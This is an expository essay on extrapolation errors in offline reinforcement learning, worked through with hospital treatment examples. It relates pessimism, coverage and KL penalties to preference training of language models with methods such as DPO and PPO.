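# Extrapolation Failures of Policies Learned Offline and Their Relevance to Aligning Language Models

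## Learning a policy from logged decisions, and how language-model training fits

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of past decisions, without trying out any actions during training. The records might be a hospital's files on how its doctors treated patients and who survived, or an online shop's history of what it recommended and what people then bought. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that this may be the only way to use reinforcement learning in medicine, since nobody would let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

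A learned policy can do better than the doctors only by making different choices, and the more its choices differ from theirs, the fewer records there are to check them against. Sometimes it settles on an action that looks excellent because hardly anyone tried it. Developers also train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on fixed collections of past judgements, usually about which of two answers is better. The same failure could happen there, and its likelihood depends on how similar the two kinds of training are.

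### The terms, with one patient

A patient arrives in intensive care. The patient's age, blood pressure and test results make up the *situation* (textbooks say "state"). The doctor chooses a treatment, which is the *action*. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, in this case 1 if the patient is alive a month later and 0 if not. The *value* of an action is the average reward it would bring in that situation, and the value of a policy is the average across all the patients it would treat.

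The way the doctors chose treatments is the *behaviour policy*, and their record of situations, actions and outcomes is the *logged data*, or log. The *support* of the behaviour policy in a given situation is the set of actions that it takes with nonzero probability. *Coverage* is the degree to which the log represents the situations and actions that another policy would produce. A treatment that doctors used four times in ten years is within their support but has very poor coverage. Four records are hardly better than none, so the term *unsupported action* includes actions that the log contains too rarely to judge as well as those it never contains.

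*Offline training* uses only the fixed log. *Online training* also collects feedback on the current policy's own actions.

### Three treatments

Suppose a hospital's records for one kind of very ill patient look like this. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in the survival rate.

| Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Recorded survival | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
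| A | 900 | 540 | 60% | about 2 points |
| B | 100 | 55 | 55% | about 5 points |
| C | 4 | 3 | 75% | about 22 points |

A learner that takes the highest average picks C. If C's true survival rate is 45%, this choice causes about 15 more deaths per 100 patients than A would. When four patients receive a treatment with a 45% survival rate, at least three survive about 24% of the time. The risk of being misled grows with the number of rarely tried treatments. If the records contained ten treatments as poor and as rare as C, at least one would look that good about 94% of the time.

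The sampling errors are not biased upward, but the learner acts on overestimates and mostly ignores underestimates. C was more likely to show one survivor or none (39%) than three or four. With one survivor or none, the learner would not have chosen C, and the error would have harmed no patient. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic value estimates of actions that the data do not cover. It makes the same point, that the error need not be positive on average but always taking the maximum estimate turns it into a persistent overestimate.

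Overestimates are a much worse problem offline because the learner can't collect new data to correct them. If a hospital gave C to its next 100 patients, about 45 would survive and the running average would fall to 46%. That would correct the mistake, but only after patients had received a worse treatment. In online training, an overestimate can even be useful, because it leads the learner to collect data where it has little. With a fixed log, the estimate for C stays at 75%. If the learner instead ranked treatments by a lower confidence bound, a deliberately cautious estimate that falls further below the average when there are fewer records, it would choose A.

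A treatment D that no doctor ever gave is a harder case. A table of averages has an empty row for D, so the gap is visible. A neural network returns a number for any input, even for D, based on whichever treatments its training has made look similar. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such an estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough data nearby.

### One decision or many

Choosing once among A, B and C is a *one-step* problem, called a contextual bandit. Much of medicine is *sequential*. The best-known patient-record studies in this field are about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor treating sepsis adjusts fluids and drugs every few hours, and each choice affects the patient's condition at the time of the next one.

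This makes poor coverage worse in two ways. First, a new policy can bring patients into conditions that the log hardly contains, so every later decision also rests on thin data. Second, errors in estimated value spread to earlier decisions. Sequential methods usually estimate the value of a current treatment as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next action the policy would choose. If the value of that next action is overestimated, like C's, the excess raises the estimate for the current treatment, and then the estimates for the treatments before it.

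Levine and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem with a deliberately easy case, in which every record contains the correct action and the learner only has to imitate it. If the learner errs with probability ε in situations like those in the log, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If it can also obtain correct answers for the situations it actually reaches, and has the same error rate there, the bound grows only as Hε. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the bounds are 25 mistakes and half a mistake, ignoring a constant that appears in both. These are worst-case figures, and real systems often do better.

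### Judging a policy from someone else's records

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced. The basic tool is the *importance weight*: the probability of a logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Write π for the new policy, μ for the behaviour policy, and s, a and r for the situation, action and reward in each of n records. The one-step estimate of the new policy's value is then

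$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

The estimate gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy would take more often than the doctors did, and less weight to the others. If a policy gives A to half the patients and B to the other half, each A record gets a weight of about 0.56, each B record gets a weight of about 5, and the estimate is 57.5%, the correct value. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 360, out of 1,004 patients.

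For the policy that always gives C, every A and B record has a weight of zero and each C record has a weight of 251. The estimate is 75%, the same figure that misled the learner, and the effective sample size is 4. Weighting corrects for how rarely the doctors chose C, but it adds no data on how C would have affected the patients who never received it. The method fails completely for treatment D, because μ is zero and there are no records to weight.

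In sequential problems, the weight of a whole course of treatment is the product of the weights at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to take the logged action at each of ten steps, the weight is 1,024, so one or two patients can determine the estimate. Levine and colleagues describe several refinements that reduce the resulting variance, but report that it remains too high in many practical problems.

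### Three different faults

Treatment C is a case of too little data on an action. Two other faults also produce a policy with a good estimated value but bad results, and people often confuse the three.

*Confounding* occurs when some factor, often unrecorded, influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose that doctors tended to keep B for the sickest patients, so that 700 of the 900 patients on A were less ill, compared with only 20 of the 100 on B. Survival among the less ill could then be 68% on A and 80% on B, and among the sickest 32% on A and 49% on B. B would have the higher survival rate in both groups, but the overall rates would still be 60% on A and 55% on B. If the file includes severity, an analyst can compare patients who were similarly ill. If it does not, ten times as many records will only make the analyst more confident in the same wrong answer.

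The reward can also measure the wrong thing. Survival at one month is easy to record, but patients and their families care about whether patients are alive after a year and in what condition. A treatment that delays death by only five weeks scores perfectly on one-month survival. A policy learned from this reward can still be bad even if the data are plentiful and the treatments were randomly assigned.

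These problems need different remedies. More patients on C would resolve the uncertainty about C. Confounding requires randomised treatment or a record of the missing factor, and a bad reward requires a better measure. A lower confidence bound guards only against scarce data. The figures for A and B are confounded, so their lower bounds would converge on the wrong values as data accumulated.

### Prompts, responses and preference pairs

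In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) draw an explicit parallel with decision problems, in which the prompt corresponds to the situation and the response to the action.

| Term | Hospital | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | the patient's condition | the prompt |
| Action | a treatment | a whole response |
| Policy | a rule for choosing treatments | the model in training |
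| Behaviour policy | the doctors' habits | whichever models or people wrote the logged responses |
| Logged data | treatment records | preference pairs: a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one |
| Reward | survival | quality, seen only through comparisons |

Training of this kind is mostly a one-step problem. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, and the response does not determine the next prompt (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The problem becomes sequential again in long conversations and for agents that take many actions in a row.

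Language-model training fits this setting loosely in some places. The number of possible actions is enormous. The Llama 3 models use about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which already allows some 16 billion two-token responses, so practically every response a model might give is missing from the log. Learning from the log therefore depends on whether it contains responses that are similar in the ways that matter, and there is no agreed measure of that similarity. A model also writes its response token by token, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new policy makes each logged token just 5% more likely than the behaviour policy did, a 200-token response gets an importance weight of about 17,000. The problem is formally a one-step problem, but its importance weights behave like those of a long sequential one.

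In the original scheme, the model being trained produces the logged responses before training starts, and people compare them, but developers often reuse pairs from elsewhere. Lambert mentions two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose preferred responses came from a large Qwen model and rejected responses from a small one.

### From pairs to a policy

The usual first step is to train a *reward model*, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the judgements:

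$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of one point means that the higher-scoring response should win 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{reward}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

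where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and 𝔼 an average over the log. Only differences between responses to the same prompt count, so the data leave the absolute level of the scores open.

The second step trains the language model to score well without straying too far from its starting point, the *reference model* π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

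*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of distance. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the penalty in terms that the hospital example makes familiar: it keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. (It also stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.) The policy that solves this problem exactly is

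$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential shows what an overestimate costs. Suppose the reward model scores one response half a point too high. With β at 0.5, the error multiplies that response's probability, relative to correctly scored ones, by 2.7. With β at 0.1 it multiplies it by 148. The penalty thus works as a soft support constraint, a rule that keeps the policy near actions found in the log, but only as far as the reference model resembles whatever wrote the log. With pairs borrowed from other models the resemblance may be slight.

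*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. They solved the last formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward constant Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the reward-model loss leaves a loss on the language model itself:

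$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as an implied reward. DPO needs no fresh responses, which reduces the compute it needs but also means that it never measures the KL divergence it was derived from. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Importance of Online Data* that this divergence is an average over the current policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from that policy.

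### The same three faults in preference data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each prompt with its two responses as a treatment given to a human judge, and the judge's choice as the outcome. In their example of confounding, doctors ask a chatbot specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them that way. A reward model trained on the doctors' ratings may then reward the jargon itself, even in answers for lay readers. This confounding arises because the same people write the prompts and judge the answers, and assigning prompts to judges at random would remove it.

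They distinguish this from poor coverage, such as when a log contains few informal answers to questions about work because those questions nearly always get formal ones. No analysis of that log can cleanly separate the effect of tone from the effect of topic.

In the wrong-measure fault, the log accurately records what the judges prefer, but the developer wanted something else. For example, judges may prefer a confident answer to a correct one. It can be hard to tell this fault from an extrapolation error. A reward model that overrates long answers may reflect a real preference among the judges, or it may have extrapolated from moderately long answers to enormous ones that no judge ever saw.

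### Offline, online and in between

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of good answers, is fully offline, and so is DPO on stored preference pairs. Training is online when the current model's own responses keep getting new feedback, as when people compare its latest answers or a program checks each new solution to a mathematics problem against the known result.

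Much of what the literature calls online training lies between the two. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), two widely used reinforcement-learning methods, the model writes fresh responses throughout training, but the scores often come from a reward model fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons. This is like building a simulator from the 1,004 hospital records. A learner could treat a million simulated patients with C, and 75% of them would survive. Fresh responses show what the policy now does and let the KL penalty apply to that behaviour, but they provide no new evidence about whether the reward model is right. A fixed AI judge has the same limitation, though it may start from better knowledge.

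Developers combine these methods. In Lambert's account of current practice, they use supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable answers one after another, often over several rounds. The labels therefore fit stages of training better than finished models.

Fresh responses can help a lot even when the reward model stays fixed. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by DPO and varied only how often it wrote new responses for the same reward model to rank. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model compares answers, with a correction for length. The model won 27% of comparisons before DPO and 53% after training on responses written before training began. With new responses every ten steps it won 82%, and with new responses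 at every step, 83%. However, the reward model favored longer answers, and in the runs with fresh responses the answers grew longer during training. The team compensated by using a length-adjusted score to choose which version of the model to keep.

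## Theory: when logged data can and cannot justify a new policy

In the three-treatment example, the learner erred once, by picking treatment C based on data from only four patients. When decisions follow one another, standard learning methods can repeat this mistake at every step and let it distort earlier decisions too. Pessimism provably prevents this under certain conditions, but we cannot confirm all of them from the log alone.

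### How Q-learning spreads an overestimate

Q-learning is a standard method for sequential problems. It maintains an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. Each record contains a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. For each record the method computes a target,

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

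and moves Q(s, a) towards it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The log supplies r and s′, but the maximum runs over every possible next action a′, including those that no doctor ever took in s′. An action with an inflated estimate is more likely to win.

Suppose that on the evening before the choice between A, B and C, doctors can either give a patient fluids on the ward or transfer the patient to a specialist unit. In the log, 65% of the 900 transferred patients survived. Patients who get fluids are, by morning, in the condition described in the three-treatment table. With no overnight reward and γ = 1, the target for fluids is the maximum of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.75, which is 0.75. The learner therefore chooses fluids over a transfer and gives C in the morning, and 45% of its patients survive instead of 65%. A million more records of evenings on fluids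 would not help, because each would get the same inflated target.

Levine and colleagues point out that this kind of training evaluates Q only in situations that the log contains, so the problems during training come from unfamiliar actions. Unfamiliar situations cause problems later, when the policy is in use.

A neural network can make the error grow. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop in which an overestimated action raises the target for a logged one. The network then raises its estimates for similar inputs, including the overestimated action. As a simple case, suppose all true rewards are zero, γ is 0.99, and the network's estimate for an unlogged next action is always 1.2 times its estimate for the logged one. Each round of training multiplies the logged estimate by 1.188, so an initial error of 0.01 exceeds 1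 after 27 rounds. Limiting estimates to the possible range would stop the growth, but the estimate for the unlogged action would stay at the top of that range.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Online learners often add a bonus for uncertainty to an action's estimated value, which makes them try unfamiliar actions. Pessimism subtracts it. For a one-step problem, let r(a) be the true average reward of action a, r̂(a) its average in the log, and b(a) an uncertainty bonus large enough that the two differ by no more than b(a). Write r(π), r̂(π) and b(π) for the averages of these quantities over the actions that a policy π takes. The pessimistic policy is

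$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\big[\hat r(\pi)-b(\pi)\big]$$

Now take any other policy π as a comparison. If the bonuses are valid for every action, then

$$r(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat\pi)-b(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat r(\pi)-b(\pi)\;\ge\;r(\pi)-2b(\pi)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the true reward cannot fall below the lower estimate. The middle one holds because π̂ has the highest lower estimate of all policies. The right-hand one holds because the log cannot underestimate π by more than b(π). Rearranging gives the guarantee:

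$$r(\pi)-r(\hat\pi)\le 2\,b(\pi)$$

The loss against any comparison policy is at most twice the bonus averaged over that policy's actions. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give essentially this proof in a footnote and call the result folklore.

The bound no longer contains b(π̂), the uncertainty of the chosen policy, so the log needs to cover only the comparison policy well. For a *greedy* rule, which picks the action with the highest average, the same steps give a bound of b(π) + b(π̂), where π̂ is now the greedy rule's choice. The second term is often large, as it is for C. Keeping this bound small requires good data on every action the rule might choose.

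Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general version. A learner that maximises any estimate can do well only if at least one good option is not badly underestimated and no option is badly overestimated. They argue that most real tasks come close to the worst case for greedy methods, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most policies have little data, so at least a few bad ones will look excellent. This claim about typical problems is plausible, but they do not prove it.

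### Lower estimates for A, B and C

For survival rates measured on n patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bonus of √(ln 20 / (2n)). The recorded rate exceeds the true rate by more than this at most 5% of the time.

| Treatment | Patients | Recorded survival | Bonus b | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 100 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| C | 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

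The pessimistic learner chooses A. If the bonuses are valid, A is at most 24 percentage points worse than B. The corresponding bound against C is 122 points, which guarantees nothing. C might be the best treatment. If its true survival rate were 90%, four patients would still produce exactly three survivors 29% of the time. Choosing A would then lead to 30 more deaths per 100 patients, without the hospital ever finding out.

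The one-in-twenty risk applies to each lower estimate separately. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger bonus that bounds the error in both directions for all actions at once. For three treatments and 95% confidence, it replaces ln 20 with ln 120. The lower estimates fall to about 0.55, 0.40 and just below zero, and A's is still the highest.

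For sequential problems, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives an algorithm that works backwards from the last decision, subtracting a bonus from each estimated target before taking the maximum. In the evening example, this lowers the morning's value from 0.75 to 0.56. Fluids are then worth at most 0.56 and a transfer about 0.61, so the learner transfers the patient. The guarantee has the same form as the one-step result. The loss is at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses that the comparison policy would meet from the first decision to the last.

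Jin and colleagues call the greedy learner's preference for overestimated actions a "spurious correlation", because its choices and its errors come from the same data. Pessimism removes this correlation from the bound but leaves the uncertainty about the comparison policy, which they prove no method can remove.

### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a ratio. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of decisions under policy π in which the situation is s and the action is a, and d^log(s, a) the same share in the log. Then

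$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\text{log}}(s,a)}$$

For a policy that always gives A, this value is 1,004/900, or about 1.1. It is about 10 for always giving B, 251 for always giving C, and infinite for always giving D, which no doctor ever gave. In a one-step problem like this one, the value is the largest importance weight the policy would produce.

*Single-policy coverage* means that C^π is modest for one good policy, and *all-policy coverage* means that it is modest for every policy, so the log must represent them all, including bad ones. The hospital has excellent single-policy coverage of A but very poor all-policy coverage. Much earlier theory assumed all-policy coverage. Hospitals rarely have it and would often be wrong to seek it, because that means giving patients treatments that doctors believe are bad.

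In a one-step problem with a single situation and N records, the pessimistic rule loses at most about √(C^π/N) relative to π, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the greedy rule has no such guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a problem in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while many rarely tried actions give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If twenty of these actions appear once each in the log, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one has a logged reward of 1, which leads the greedy rule to pass over the best action. They also prove that for any log size of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action accounts for about 91% of the data and the greedy rule still loses almost 0.3 on average.

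Counting records doesn't work when nearly every situation is new, so Jin and colleagues also analyse problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. An action then has a small bonus if its features resemble combinations of features in the log, even if nobody ever took that exact action. For example, a log might contain equal numbers of patients on 10 mg and 20 mg of a drug, and the model might assume that survival changes linearly with dose. The bonus for 200 mg is then about 37 times as large as the bonus for 15 mg. However, both shrink as the log grows, so with enough patients on 10 mg and 20 mg the method will treat its estimate for 200 mg as reliable too. That estimate will be badly wrong if the drug becomes toxic at 100 mg.

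### Staying close to the log

A support constraint keeps the policy on or near logged actions and needs no estimate of uncertainty. Taken literally, it would still allow C, which four patients received, so in practice it needs a threshold, such as excluding actions that make up less than 1% of the records.

Many methods instead limit a distance such as KL divergence from the behaviour policy. This limit can be too strict where the data have the best coverage. If doctors had assigned ten treatments by lottery, every treatment would be well covered, but a tight KL limit would force the learned policy to keep choosing almost at random. A support constraint would let it settle on the best treatment. Levine and colleagues therefore conclude that a KL constraint, though convenient, is not always ideal.

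Both kinds of rule usually depend on the proportion of records that contain an action, whereas pessimism depends on the number of those records. Suppose the hospital's log becomes 100 times larger with the same proportions and survival rates. C now has 400 patients, 75% survival and a lower estimate of about 0.69, so the pessimistic learner switches to it. The 1% threshold still excludes C. With a KL penalty towards the doctors' habits and β at 0.1, as in the earlier language-model example, the learned policy would give C to fewer than 2% of patients however large the log became.

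Buckman and colleagues show that penalties for leaving the logged policy are a crude form of pessimism that treats every departure as maximally uncertain. Methods that use these penalties may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues conclude that methods that actually estimate uncertainty are strictly better in principle.

Copying the log can beat pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that if a problem has a single situation and the best action makes up more than half of the log, picking the most common action has an expected loss that falls exponentially with the number of records. The bound for pessimism falls only as one over the square root of that number. If the best action makes up less than half of the log, picking the most common one can fail completely. No single setting of the pessimistic penalty achieves the best possible rate in both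 cases. But in one-step problems with at least two situations, pessimism achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, however common the best actions are in the log.

### Optimism does as well in the worst case

The most serious theoretical objection to pessimism comes from Xiao and colleagues. They compare pessimism, greedy choice, and optimism, which adds the bonus that pessimism subtracts, on one-step problems with a single situation. All three are *minimax optimal*, meaning that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss.

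The worst case depends on the action with the fewest records, which is C in the hospital. C might be much better or much worse than A, and four patients are too few to tell which, so a pessimist risks losing heavily by avoiding C and an optimist by choosing it. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every problem. Any rule that does well on one problem does far worse than a different sensible rule on some other problem.

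Pessimism does well if the log covers at least one good action, whereas optimism needs the log to cover all the actions that are worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. Xiao and colleagues compare the two when the well-covered actions are chosen at random. With ten actions, five of them well covered, their loss bound for pessimism is smaller than the one for optimism at least 99.6% of the time. With two actions, each rule has the smaller bound about half the time. Their simulations show the same pattern in actual losses.

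Xiao and colleagues also offer a criterion that measures a rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action. Pessimism is nearly optimal by this criterion, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. But the criterion favours rules that do well when the best action has good data, which is what pessimism is designed to do, and Xiao and colleagues present it as a characterisation of pessimism. The minimax result of Jin and colleagues is consistent with this, since it also measures loss relative to uncertainty about the best policy.

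The case for pessimism therefore depends on where the log came from. Doctors usually avoid treatments they have reason to think harmful, so a common treatment is likely to be at least decent, and a rare one may be rare because doctors thought it harmful. But if the log came from people who consistently overlooked the best option, a pessimistic policy would overlook it too.

### Uncertainty in neural networks

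The guarantee requires a bonus that is large enough for every action. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bonus for a table of counts, but there is no equivalent for an ordinary neural network. If the learner gave C only a quarter of the proper bonus, C's lower estimate would be about 0.60, higher than A's 0.56, and the original failure would return.

Levine and colleagues explain why uncertainty estimates that work for online exploration may be inadequate offline. In online exploration, the range of plausible values must include good behaviour, but it can also include a lot of bad behaviour, because trying an action reveals the error. Offline learning requires an accurate measure of how reliable each value is. If the range is too narrow, the learner exploits errors in the value estimates, and if it is too wide, the learner hardly improves on the logged behaviour.

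In 2020, Levine and colleagues and Buckman and colleagues both reported that policy constraints were more practical than methods based purely on uncertainty, despite being weaker in theory. Policy constraints tended to perform better, and Buckman and colleagues thought that neural networks had no usable uncertainty measure except a crude one that treats every departure from the logged behavior alike. A common alternative, used in conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the values of unfamiliar actions directly during training. This avoids a separate uncertainty estimate, but the developer still has to decide how much to lower the values, and lowering them too much makes the learner reject good actions that have little data.

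### Too many situations, and hidden causes

A log with good coverage can still be too small. For one-step problems with S unrelated situations and N logged records, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N, where C* is the coverage ratio of the best policy. If C* is 2, which is excellent, and there are 10,000 kinds of patient, reaching a loss of about 0.1 takes on the order of a million records. Levine and colleagues also cite a proof that, in the worst case, the error of every offline method grows with the square of the number of steps in a sequence.

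These results describe the hardest problems, but real problems usually have structure. If similar patients respond similarly, for example, a learner can pool their records. In the linear problems of Jin and colleagues, the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of situations. The learner still has to know the right features, and it needs many more records when there are many features.

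Confounding is a separate problem that more data can't solve. Jin and colleagues assume that the log is *compliant*, meaning that, given the recorded situation and action, the outcome follows the same probabilities as in the real process the policy will face. Doctors may choose treatments in any way that uses only recorded information. A doctor who responds to a patient's appearance without recording it can break this assumption.

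The earlier confounded example shows how badly the guarantee can then fail. Doctors kept B for the sickest patients, and the recorded survival rates were 60% on A and 55% on B. About 58% of patients would have survived if everyone had received A, and about 71% if everyone had received B. With 100 times as many records and no note of severity, the lower estimates would be about 60% for A and 54% for B. The learner would choose A, and the formula would put its loss against B at no more than 2.4 points, when the true loss would be about 13 points. An analyst could enlarge the bonus to allow for hidden causes, but the size of that allowance would have to come from outside the log, and it would not shrink as records accumulated.

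### Assumptions that the log cannot confirm

The most practical use of the guarantee is to compare the pessimistic policy with the doctors' own. The log covers the doctors' policy by definition, and the calculation doesn't require knowing the best policy. Averaged over the doctors' choices, the bonus in the three-treatment table is about 0.05, so the pessimistic policy should be at most 10 points worse than current practice. More records would lower this limit. This is a meaningful safety guarantee if the log is compliant and future patients resemble past ones, but it does not show that the new policy is an improvement.

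Theorems that guarantee a nearly optimal policy assume that the log covers the best policy, which nobody can check without knowing what that policy is. An analyst can count the records that match a particular candidate policy. But for a sequence of decisions, the analyst must first predict what conditions patients would reach under the candidate, and the log may contain few examples of those conditions. Gulcehre and colleagues consider coverage assumptions improbable or impossible to assess in large, complex tasks, and rely mainly on experiments instead.

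More recent work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a pessimistic method for sequences of treatments that takes a patient's whole history into account. The paper notes that many statistical methods require every treatment to have some chance of being used for every history, which clinical guidelines and doctors' preferences often rule out. Its method does not need that condition, but it needs a valid bound on the error of its predictions about patients. The paper derives such bounds when a patient's next condition either depends linearly on known features or follows a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model) with a known measure of similarity between cases.

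Logged data can reveal violations of assumptions like these among the actions it records, but it can't confirm that the assumptions hold for actions nobody took. The bonus depends on them most for those untried actions, which for a language model include almost every response it might write.

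## Theory: how preference training can favour responses outside its data

Each record in a preference log compares two of an enormous number of possible responses. DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, but its loss does not require the probability taken from the rejected response to go to the preferred one. Some or most of it can go to a response nobody has judged.

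### A third response

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a minimal example with one prompt and three responses. The log contains a single pair, in which a judge preferred y₁ to y₂. The reference model gives each of these half the time and never gives y₃. If the trained model gives y₁ with probability a and y₂ with probability b, the DPO loss is

$$L=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

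This reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero, whatever the value of a.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Best policy with a KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

PPO with a KL penalty cannot produce the 90% policy, because the penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by maximising a fitted reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

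The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, but language models give every response at least a tiny probability. Suppose the reference model gave y₃ 0.1% of the time and β were 0.1. If a reward model scored y₃ just 0.84 points above y₁, and y₂ far below both, PPO would also learn to give y₃ 90% of the time. The log has no comparisons with y₃ that could correct this score. Both methods can therefore fail in this way, but a developer can cap a reward model's scores, whereas DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no natural limit.

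Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 11% to 23%. The reward model made similar mistakes, but PPO's KL penalty kept the probabilities of the affected responses low.

### How a small error can take most of the probability

For a given prompt, let z be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Many penalties are β times the average of a convex function f(z) over the reference model's responses. Per unit of probability moved to a response, a small shift adds the response's reward r to the average reward and βf′(z) to the penalty. At the best policy, no shift between responses can increase reward minus penalty, so r − βf′(z) must be the same for every response. For KL divergence, f(z) is z log z and f′(z) is log z + 1. Solving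 for z gives the policy that DPO's derivation starts from, in which a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β).

Now suppose that a response has a reference probability of 0.001, that the reward model wrongly scores it one point above all the others, and that β is 0.1. The error multiplies its relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000:

$$\frac{0.001\times 22{,}026}{0.001\times 22{,}026+0.999}\approx 0.96$$

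A response that the reference model gave once in a thousand times now makes up about 96% of the output. The KL penalty for this policy is about 0.64 points, but the estimated reward rises by 0.96 points, so training favours the change. The penalty is weak because the amount it adds per unit of extra probability grows only with the logarithm of z, the ratio of the response's new probability to its reference probability. Going from 10 times to 1,000 times the reference probability raises that amount by less than half a point.

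### A steeper penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on *chi-squared divergence*, for which f(z) is ½(z − 1)². Together with the KL term, this gives a price of

$$\beta f'(z)=\beta\,(z+\log z)$$

Raising the overrated response to 96% would now add a penalty of about 96 points per unit of probability at the margin, for an estimated gain of one point. The best policy instead has z at about 8.8 for the overrated response and 0.99 for the others, which gives the overrated response about 0.9% of the probability.

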